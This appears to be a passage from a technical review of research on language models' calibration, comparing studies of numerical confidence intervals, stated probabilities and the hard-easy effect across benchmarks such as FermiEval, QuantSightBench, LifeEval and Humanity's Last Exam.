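The simplest approach is to ask the model for a lower and an upper bound. Bahaj and colleagues also define each bound. For a 90% interval, there should be a 5% chance that the answer is below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it is above the upper bound. Qin and Andriushchenko also ask for a median, which helps when the uncertainty is lopsided. For example, a start-up's funding might be ten times the best estimate, but it can't be less than zero.

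Some prompts ask for more of the distribution. Renda, Ross and Andreas, in *OpenEstimate*, compare three ways of doing this:

- **Quantiles.** The model gives its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The outer two form a 90% interval and the 25th and 75th form a 50% interval.
- **Mean and standard deviation.** The model names a type of distribution, then gives its best guess and a standard deviation for its uncertainty.
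- **Parameters.** The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gives the parameters in that distribution's own form.

The second and third methods let the questioner compute an interval at any level. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. If a model estimates the average height of men in a country at 175 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, its 90% interval is 170.9 to 179.1 cm.

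Parameters are easier to get wrong. A lognormal distribution suits positive, skewed quantities such as prices, and its parameters μ and σ describe the logarithm of the quantity. For a median of $30, μ should be ln 30, or about 3.4. A model that gives μ as 30 has put the median at e³⁰ dollars, or about ten trillion. The prompt in *OpenEstimate* warns against this mistake. With μ = 3.4 and σ = 0.5, the 90% interval is roughly $13 to $68.

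The prompts also specify that the interval should express the model's uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. Men's heights vary by many centimetres, but a model may be able to estimate their average to within one or two. Confusing the two would make the interval much too wide.

Renda and colleagues tried all three methods on GPT-4o and on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found no important difference in performance. So the best method is probably the one that leaves the least room for mistakes, which for a large table means asking for two bounds and perhaps a median.

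### Asking for more confidence

Epstein and colleagues used FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions from Science Olympiad competitions, to test whether models' intervals widen enough at higher confidence levels. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They used 500 questions to fit corrections and 500 for testing. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model gave intervals at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%, with each bound a whole power of ten.

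The 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average, and coverage stayed roughly constant as the confidence level rose. The low coverage is more striking because the intervals were rounded to whole powers of ten, so an honest model's 99% interval would often have to include slightly more than 99% of its probability.

Bahaj and colleagues found the same thing at lower levels. They took 6,926 questions with numerical answers from MMLU, two medical exam datasets and FinQA, a set of questions about company finances. They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for intervals at five levels. Both studies used GPT-4o mini, so its results can go side by side:

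| Level requested | FermiEval | MMLU | Medical | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | | 69% | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | | 68% | 60% | 16% |
| 80% | | 68% | 61% | 18% |
| 90% | 63% | 68% | 60% | 19% |
| 95% | 59% | 67% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 64% | | | |

On the medical questions, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the true answer equally often whether it was asked for 60% or 95% intervals, so it looks perfectly calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. Testing only one confidence level can therefore be misleading. On MMLU, the model was underconfident when asked for 60% intervals.

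High confidence could explain part of this. For example, one medical question asks how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine doctors recommend, and a model that is sure the answer is 3 can reasonably give "3 to 3" at every confidence level. But that doesn't explain the misses at 95%, where a model that isn't sure should give a wider range.

The FinQA results need a separate caveat because the questions come from company reports, but the published prompt template has no place for the report. A model without the report could hardly know the answer, though a calibrated one would have given very wide intervals.

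Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the level requested and the width of the interval. This is weak evidence because some answers run into the trillions, and a few huge intervals can distort the correlation. The flat coverage is stronger evidence. When they measured width relative to the size of the bounds, the intervals were widest for FinQA and narrowest for MMLU, so the models did give wider ranges on harder material but didn't adjust them to the percentage in the prompt.

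Newer models do respond to the requested confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but not by enough, so coverage fell further below the requested level. Naming a level also raised coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a level and 75.3% when it asked for a 90% interval. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6%.

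GPT-4o mini's 99% intervals on FermiEval missed the true answer 36% of the time, and their average interval score was 237.6, measured in powers of ten. At the 99% level, the score is the interval's width plus 200 times the distance by which it misses. Even if the intervals were ten powers of ten wide on average, the average distance outside them would be (237.6 − 10)/200 = 1.14. Averaged over only the 36% that missed, that is about 3.2 powers of ten, or a factor of more than a thousand.

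Slightly wider intervals wouldn't have covered most of that distance. A few extreme questions may account for much of it, since the answers can range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. The official answers are also estimates, and any mistakes in them count against the models.

### Population statistics and forecasts

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found much lower coverage with stronger models. They asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, 100 from each of four sources: a personality survey, a US health survey (NHANES), a collection of health statistics by country (NCD-RisC), and job data from the recruitment site Glassdoor. A typical question was what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the statistics from raw data so that models couldn't just recall a published figure.

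The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%. The median error of the estimates was about 23% for Opus and about 90% for Haiku. On the health survey, the models tended to guess too low, with a median estimate of 18.0% compared with a true median of 40.3%.

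These figures exclude replies that lacked three usable numbers, mostly refusals or requests for clarification. Several models gave such replies to more than a tenth of the questions. If those were the harder questions, coverage over all 400 would probably have been even lower.

QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko's test of forecasting, gave much better results. It has 1,000 questions drawn from news stories. Their answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question is how large the silver supply deficit was in 2025, in millions of ounces. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

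| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the eleven models tested reached 90% coverage, but the best were much closer to their target than any model in Hobor and colleagues' study. All eleven gave wider intervals, relative to the true value, where their estimates were less accurate. Models with higher coverage didn't always have better interval scores. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4, although its intervals contained slightly fewer of the true values. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still missed often.

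Coverage was worse for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to poor awareness of scale.

Mistakes with units could also contribute. If a model answers in millions when the answer is scored in single units, it is off by a factor of a million, which adds 20 × ln(1,000,000) = 276 to its log interval score on that question. One such mistake in every twelve questions would raise the average by 23, close to Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 23.7 on the largest answers. An easy check would be to look for answers that are off by a factor of almost exactly a thousand or a million.

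*OpenEstimate* falls between these two studies. Its 178 questions are about averages in Glassdoor, NHANES and PitchBook (a database of company finances), often with several conditions attached. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models gave a full distribution for each answer, and Renda and colleagues counted how often the true value lay within a given number of standard deviations of the mean.

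If a model's normal distributions are calibrated, about 95% of true values should lie within two standard deviations of the predicted mean. For the best models, more than 80% did on Glassdoor and NHANES, but on PitchBook the share reached 80% only within three standard deviations. The models were somewhat underconfident on Glassdoor and overconfident on the other two datasets. Greater stated uncertainty was a good sign of larger errors on NHANES, but not a reliable one on Glassdoor or PitchBook.

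Renda and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with estimates from small random samples of the real data. The estimate from o4-mini was closer to the truth than one based on five data points on 74% of the NHANES questions, 51% of the PitchBook questions and 37% of the Glassdoor questions.

### Why coverage differs so much

| Study | Questions | Level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 99% | About 65% on average |
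| Bahaj and colleagues | Exams, medicine and finance | 95% | 6% to 80% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts, with news search | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Renda and colleagues | Averages in subgroups | Two standard deviations (about 95%) | Over 80% for the best models on two of three sources |

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the two 2026 studies with the lowest and highest coverage, because some models appear in both. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 42.6% of Hobor and colleagues' statistics with 95% intervals. With 90% intervals, which should cover fewer answers, it covered between 65% and 73%, depending on its reasoning setting, in a version of QuantSightBench that supplied background information instead of a search tool.

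A perfectly calibrated model would have the same coverage on easy and hard questions, because it would widen its intervals when it knew less. Real models widen them too little, so their coverage depends heavily on how accurate their estimates are. This would explain why Haiku did so much worse than Opus. It also fits a pattern in QuantSightBench, where coverage was about 86% when a model needed one round of searching and 65% when it needed five. Coverage probably fell because models search more on hard questions, not because the extra searches did any harm.

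Access to information also matters, but it doesn't always help. In QuantSightBench, background information generally improved coverage, and the search tool improved it further, especially for weaker models. But in a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search made estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled, perhaps because the exact statistics weren't published anywhere and a search could find only figures for a different group or year.

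### Two meanings of "confidence interval"

Another possible reason for the low coverage is that the models answered a different question from the one intended. Hobor and colleagues describe their intervals as credible intervals, which express a belief about an unknown value, but their sample prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval". In survey statistics, that phrase usually describes sampling error, or how much a result might differ from the population's true value because the survey reached only some people.

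Sampling error has nothing to do with how much the model knows. If 20% of 500 respondents give a certain answer, the 95% confidence interval is

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 20% ± 3.5 points

A model could guess 20% with hardly any evidence and still add "16.5% to 23.5%", as a report on such a survey would.

This could produce coverage as low as Hobor and colleagues observed. If the true value were 20%, a median error of 23% would put half of Opus's estimates off by more than 4.6 percentage points, so an interval of ±3.5 points would miss the true value more than half the time. But ordinary overconfidence could produce intervals of the same width, so we can't tell from the coverage figures alone which happened.

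*OpenEstimate* partly tests whether wording affects coverage, since it shares two sources with Hobor and colleagues but clearly asks for the model's own uncertainty. Its quantile prompt, for example, explains the 5th percentile as a value with only a 5% chance that the truth is lower. Coverage was much better, even with older models, which supports the idea that wording matters. However, the prompts also asked for detailed reasoning and a full distribution, and the questions were different.

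Other evidence suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. FermiEval also used the term "confidence interval", and coverage was poor even though counting pennies on Pennsylvania couldn't involve a survey. Bahaj and colleagues spelled out what each bound meant, and their models' intervals still didn't reflect the requested confidence level. The misreading probably lowered coverage in Hobor and colleagues' study, but fixing it probably wouldn't raise coverage to 95%.

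A few simple experiments would help:

- Ask the same 400 questions twice, once for a "95% confidence interval" and once for two numbers that the model thinks have a 95% chance of containing the value in the dataset. If the misreading matters, the second version should have much better coverage.
- Add a sample size to the question. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so intervals for a survey of 20,000 people should be a tenth as wide as for a survey of 200. A model that is reporting its own ignorance should change its interval much less.
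- Show the model ten of its own intervals and ask how many contain the true value. If it says five, it didn't mean them as 95% intervals in the first place.

### Seeing only part of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory of why coverage stops rising. They suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that each query gives the model access to only a slice of it. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between queries. The model treats the slice as if it were the whole distribution. They call this the perception tunnel.

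The consequences are easiest to see in percentiles of the full distribution. Suppose the slice runs from I to I + β, where I is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. When asked for a 1 − α interval, the model cuts α/2 of the slice's probability from each end:

- position of the lower bound = I + αβ/2
- position of the upper bound = I + β − αβ/2
- probability between them = β(1 − α)

(The paper's appendix misprints the last expression as (1 − α)/β.) If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage equals β(1 − α), which cannot exceed β. With β = 0.7, a 90% interval covers 63%, a 99% interval covers 69.3%, and a 99.8% interval covers 69.9%, so asking for still more confidence would add almost no coverage.

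Repeating the question does help, because the slice moves. With β = 0.7 and 90% intervals, the lower bound is equally likely to be anywhere from the 3.5th to the 33.5th percentile of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of the lower bounds is therefore at 3.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 5, the true 5th percentile of the distribution, which is where the lower bound of a 90% interval should be. By the same argument, the 95th percentile of the upper bounds is the true 95th percentile.

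This works for any β. The lower bound's position is spread evenly over a range that starts at αβ/2 and has length 1 − β, so its α/2 quantile is

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

The questioner therefore doesn't need to know how narrow the model's view is. But the method needs many queries. Estimating a 5th percentile takes at least several dozen, and estimating the 0.5th percentile, which is needed for a 99% interval, takes hundreds. Epstein and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the right values, but their tables of results cover only other corrections.

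The results at lower levels are hard to reconcile with the theory, which implies that coverage is proportional to the requested level. Going from 60% to 95% should therefore multiply coverage by 1.58. FermiEval hardly tests this because its levels start at 90%, so the predicted increase is small. On Bahaj and colleagues' medical questions, GPT-4o mini's coverage was 60% at both levels. That requires β = 1 at the lower level and β = 0.63 at the higher one, but the theory uses the same β for both. On MMLU, the 60% intervals had 69% coverage, which is impossible for any β if the full distribution is calibrated. A simpler explanation is that this model gives much the same interval at any requested level.

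Bahaj and colleagues also combined repeated intervals, which allows a rough check of whether the bounds move around as much as the theory requires. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound from n replies should give an average coverage of

β(1 − α) + (1 − β) × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Here are the predictions for three 90% intervals from GPT-4o mini, with β calculated from the coverage of single intervals:

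| Questions | One interval | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, observed | Bounds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68% | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Medical | 60% | 77% | 71% | 57% |
| FinQA | 19% | 58% | 35% | 19% |

As the theory predicts, combining intervals improves coverage and averaging their bounds doesn't. This is weak support, because combining intervals can never reduce coverage. The gains were smaller than predicted on all three datasets, and much smaller on FinQA. The replies seem too similar for a randomly moving slice to be the main problem.

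One could test the theory directly by asking for perhaps 100 intervals per question, applying the quantile method, and measuring the coverage of the resulting intervals. If coverage fell well short of the nominal level, either the theory or its assumption of a calibrated full distribution would be wrong. A second test doesn't require true answers. Because the whole slice moves, replies with a high lower bound should also have a high upper bound. The theory as it stands would be refuted if repeated replies instead widened and narrowed around a fixed centre.

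### Reading the spread from inside the model

If a model's written bounds are a poor guide to its uncertainty, its activations may be a better one. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, studied this with Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it a series of numbers and had it write the next one.

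For each of about 66,000 artificial series, the researchers sampled 100 continuations from the model to see how widely its predictions varied. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's activations at the end of the series, before it had written any digit of its prediction. The probe first predicted the order of magnitude and then the value within it, because otherwise the largest numbers would have dominated its training.

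The training penalty for a quantile τ is called the pinball loss. If the probe predicts q and the sample is y, the loss is

the larger of τ(y − q) and (1 − τ)(q − y)

For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit that the estimate q is too low and 0.05 for each unit that it is too high. When 5% of the samples are above q, the effects of moving it slightly cancel out, which is also why the interval score rewards honest bounds.

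The probe recovered the spread of the model's samples well. Its 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the samples, depending on the scale of the numbers, and its 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%. On real series, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of samples when it was trained on similar data, 82.1% when the datasets were not in its training data, and 67.7% when it was trained only on artificial series.

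This coverage is measured on the model's own samples, not on the true next values. Suppose a model's 100 samples for a series all fall between 40 and 60, and the true next value is 80. A probe's interval of 42 to 58 may describe the model's predictions perfectly, with 90 of the 100 samples inside it, and still miss the true value. If the model makes this kind of mistake on every series, the probe can have perfect coverage of the samples and zero coverage of the true values.

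Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's single best predictions with the true next values and found errors close to the model's. The probe is about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples and takes less compute. This comparison doesn't show whether the intervals are calibrated, which would require counting how many true values they contain. A probe could also be trained on true values instead of samples.

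FermiEval provides some evidence that a model's internal distribution can be closer to the truth than the bounds it writes. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for only the power of ten, as a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. Starting with the most likely number, they added up the probabilities until the total passed the requested confidence level.

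| Level requested | Coverage, written bounds | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, written bounds | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token probabilities gave much better coverage at every level, so the model's distribution over answers was considerably wider than the intervals it wrote. At 90%, however, the interval score got worse because the penalty for the extra width exceeded the reduction in the penalty for misses. Coverage also levelled off at about 90%, perhaps partly because only 20 tokens were available, which cut off the tails of the distribution.

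## Categorical and numerical questions compared

Studies of multiple-choice questions and studies of numerical intervals have mostly used different models, questions and scores. Poor interval coverage therefore doesn't show that models judge their confidence worse when the answer is a number. Testing that would require the same models to answer both kinds of question and state the same kind of confidence.

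Michael and colleagues did this in a preregistered study, which means that they committed to their main analyses in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which think at length before replying (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4), and six were ordinary chat models. The categorical questions came from five sets:

- **BoolQ:** true-or-false general knowledge
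- **SciQ:** science questions with four options
- **SAT-EN:** reading comprehension from the US college entrance exam
- **LSAT-AR:** logic puzzles with five options from the law school exam
- **HaluEval:** ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately wrong, for which the model only states how likely the answer is to be right

The numerical set is LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For an American man who has reached 25, the sample reply is a guess of 78, with 35% confidence that it is within five years.

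LifeEval doesn't score this against one man's death. US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the chance that a guess k is within r years can be calculated:

chance = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of P(alive at age i) × P(dying at age i, if alive then)

If 30% of such deaths in the tables fall between 73 and 83, the sample reply is overconfident by five percentage points, and luck does not affect this score.

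Overall, the models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. That gap hides large differences between the question sets. These are averages of the published figures for the eleven models:

| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| BoolQ | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
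| LifeEval | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| HaluEval | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |

(For HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of the ready-made answers that were right. Counting the six sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the headline figures depend on the mix of questions.)

The models were less overconfident on LifeEval than on the two categorical sets where their accuracy was similar. Asking for a number doesn't seem to make stated confidence worse in itself, at least when the question specifies a tolerance.

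Models with good calibration on one answer type also tended to have good calibration on the other. If we average each model's ECE over the five categorical sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first and Claude Haiku 3 comes last, and the same is true on LifeEval. The rank correlation over all eleven models is about 0.7. But a good average can hide very bad results on particular sets:

| Model | ECE, LifeEval | Lowest categorical ECE | Highest categorical ECE |
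|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.01 (LSAT-AR) | 0.15 (BoolQ) |
| o3 | 0.03 | 0.02 (HaluEval) | 0.22 (SAT-EN) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 (SciQ) | 0.45 (HaluEval) |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.05 (SciQ) | 0.50 (LSAT-AR) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 (SciQ) | 0.42 (LSAT-AR) |

For most of these models, results vary far more among categorical sets than they typically do between categorical and numerical questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on LifeEval, but that result would not have predicted its overconfidence on HaluEval, where its average confidence was 96% and 52% of its answers were right.

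### The hard-easy effect

Much of the variation comes from difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists have called the hard-easy effect since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too. On LifeEval, the models' stated confidence of being within one year averaged 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, when the true chance was 92.0%.

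According to a well-known argument, this effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 90% chance on the other half, but can't distinguish the two halves. Its best strategy is to state 70% confidence every time, which makes it perfectly calibrated overall. But if we sort the questions by difficulty, it is 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

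The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty directly changes how often the model is right, but it changes stated confidence only as far as the model detects it. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, and the two differ on very easy and very hard questions. This can happen without any motive to seem clever or any general bias towards high numbers. Michael and colleagues think noise explains only part of their result, because a model can also lack relevant knowledge without detecting the gap.

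The artefact is a less convincing explanation on LifeEval than elsewhere. Researchers usually judge difficulty from the answers themselves, so questions that a model got wrong through bad luck look hard. LifeEval measures difficulty as one minus the best chance that any guess could achieve, according to the life tables. The prompt also states the tolerance, and "within 1 year" shows that the question is hard, so a stated confidence of 34% is not justified.

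Michael and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the true chance does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
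| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed ages almost as well as possible. The best guesses would have fallen within the required range 56.8% of the time on average. The groups differed in how accurately they stated the chance of being close. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%, so it gave much the same figure whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty. Rounding wasn't the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of 5% in 99% of its replies and still had an ECE of only 0.063.

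Some models may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every reply for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and 50% from o3, but in fewer than 1% from the two Claude reasoning models, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Those two still had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than the best chat model, GPT-4o (0.085). So recalling the tables probably helped, but models could do well without quoting them. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only replies with no sign of the tables.

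### Known chances and missing knowledge

An ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval can occur alongside 95% intervals that contain the truth less than half the time because LifeEval's questions are about a known chance. Nobody can say when a particular man will die, but the correct probability follows from public statistics about people like him. A model that has learned how American lifespans vary has the information it needs to give that probability.

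The questions in the interval studies were mostly about fixed facts that the model could estimate only roughly, such as the share of Germans with a certain personality trait. The right width for such an interval depends on how wrong the model's estimate is likely to be, which no published table lists. A model could give the spread of American lifespans to within a point or two and still be unable to detect that its figure for rainfall in Suriname is off by a third.

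LifeEval also differs from those studies in format, since it asks for a probability and not for a range. Because both things differ at once, the existing results can't show which one matters more. Filling in the other two corners of this table would:

| | The model gives a probability for a set width | The model gives a range for a set probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chance** | LifeEval | A 90% range for the same man's age at death |
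| **Missing knowledge** | The chance that its estimate of a country's rainfall is within 5% | A 90% range for the country's rainfall |

If the format causes the poor performance, models should do badly at the top right and well at the bottom left. If missing knowledge causes it, the pattern should be reversed.

### Judging a range and producing one

Psychologists have studied the second difference in people for decades. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) builds on earlier findings that people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, but that the same people are extremely overconfident when they have to produce intervals. Haran's dissertation on overly narrow intervals cites a typical result, that people's 90% intervals contain the answer about half the time.

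Soll and Klayman found a similar contrast in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004). They asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The correct answers fell inside these intervals much less often than people expected. People were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers.

Two-option questions and intervals differ in many ways, though. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments that allow a tighter comparison. Participants were overconfident when they produced intervals, but the bias almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same intervals contained the same quantities. Differences in the quantities or ranges therefore can't explain the result.

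*The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) offers an explanation. In its model, people accurately describe the examples they can recall, but wrongly assume that those examples are representative of the wider population. This mistake does little harm when people judge a range they are given, but a lot when they have to produce one themselves.

For example, suppose you have to estimate a city's population and can recall the populations of four comparable cities. Assume these four are a random sample.

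1. To judge a range that someone gives you, you count how many of your four cities fall inside it. With only four, the share is crude, but it is right on average.
2. To produce a range, you might go from the smallest of the four to the largest. The unknown city is equally likely to take any of five places in the order of size, and two of those places are outside your range. Its chance of being inside is therefore 3/5, or 60%, even though the range covers everything you can recall.

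The range of n examples has a coverage of (n − 1)/(n + 1), so reaching 90% takes 19 examples. This resembles Epstein and colleagues' theory that a model has access to only part of its own distribution and uses that part as if it were the whole.

In this example, the remedy fails if you judge your own range with the same four cities in mind, because all four are inside it and you will be as overconfident as before. The judge needs a range from another source or a fresh set of examples. This suggests that a language model should at least judge its range in a new session, although it is far from clear that a model "recalls" different examples each time.

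Haran based a method on this finding. It divides all possible values into ranges, and the person gives a probability for each, much as in the earlier table for the area of Iceland. The method reduced the bias and sometimes eliminated it.

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for language models, with one model both producing intervals and judging them on the same questions. The experiment would need only self-probing on a set of intervals. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the truth 75% of the time. If its average confidence in them is 75% when it judges them in new sessions, it has information about its errors that its intervals don't reflect, whereas an average of 90% would mean that switching from producing intervals to judging them doesn't help. The test should include narrower and wider versions of each interval, because otherwise the model could guess that the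 original was meant to be a 90% interval and repeat that number.

The results on HaluEval are a reason not to expect too much. The models judged answers that someone else had written, and they were still 17 points overconfident. Results ranged from o3, whose mean confidence was within two points of the share of answers that were correct, to Claude Sonnet 4, whose mean confidence was 44 points too high. However, the prompt told the models that the answers were their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this raises confidence, so a neutral prompt might have led to less overconfidence.

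### Humanity's Last Exam

The models in these comparisons are now old. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more current source, a set of the same name with 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The model states a confidence from 0% to 100% with each reply, so the data could show whether calibration differs by answer format.

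There seems to be no published breakdown of calibration error by question type for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues split accuracy by subject. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam and the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test both give each model a single calibration error for all the questions. The omission is surprising because the figure has some influence. The Center for AI Safety uses miscalibration on this exam as one of six tests in its Risk Index for new models, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

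Overall calibration errors have fallen but are still large. Scale's measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the exam came out, models typically had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39 points. Published errors for the twelve most accurate models range from 20 to 57 points.

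Splitting these figures by format would only partly help compare categorical and numerical questions. The "exact answers" include names and formulas as well as numbers, and all of them are either right or wrong, so none are estimates. The selection rules also differed. Exact-answer questions were kept only if several leading models failed to answer them correctly, but multiple-choice questions could be kept if the models did no better than chance. An accurate confidence for a guess is 20% or 25% on a multiple-choice question and close to 0% on an exact-answer question.

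The exam provides more evidence of the hard-easy effect. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared it with GSM8K, which is now easy for these models.

| Model | Confidence, exam | Accuracy, exam | Confidence, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 84% | 96.7% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 99% | 96.9% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 13.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
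| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 100% | 96.4% |

All four models were badly overconfident on the hard questions, and o3 was clearly underconfident on the easy ones. On the exam, o3 had by far the lowest calibration error, at 34 points. But its percentages were spread almost evenly across the scale, and replacing them with random numbers only raised the error to 36.

Some of the apparent overconfidence on the exam comes from faulty questions and answer keys. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Across seven models, calibration error on text questions fell by 7 to 10 points after the repairs. GPT-5.2's error fell from 45 to 36, and from 63 to 28 on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

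The true reduction may be smaller, because the experts who made the final decisions used answers from leading models to help find mistakes, which would tend to favour corrections that agree with models. The lowest error after the repairs was still 32 points, so wrong answer keys explain only part of the problem. They may also affect easier sets such as BoolQ, where eight quite different models all got between 83% and 86% of the questions right, as one would expect if many of the remaining "errors" were mistakes in the labels.

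### Tables with both kinds of column

Researchers who work with tables have usually avoided the difference between categorical and numerical answers by turning every column into a yes-or-no question. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) did this in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, using records from a US census survey of about 3.2 million people. They described each person in a list of short sentences, then asked the model about a detail the list left out. For income, they asked the model to choose between "below $50,000" and "above $50,000".

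As in LifeEval, the details don't determine the answer. Two people with the same age, job and education can have different incomes, so the best reply is often far from 0% or 100%. The prompt also specifies that the respondents lived in the US in 2018, because the right probability depends on the population.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with 2 to 141 billion parameters. When they read the token probabilities of the two options, models that had only been pretrained were too unsure, and models trained to follow instructions were too sure. When they instead asked for the probability as a number, the instruction-trained models were much better calibrated but slightly worse at telling high earners from low earners. These models are old now, but the result agrees with Tian and colleagues' early finding in favour of asking and extends it to outcomes that are partly random.

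In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 31 tables from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. They split each numerical column at its median and asked, for each categorical column, whether the value was the most common one, which gave 316 tasks in total. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the median ECE across the tables' main tasks was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

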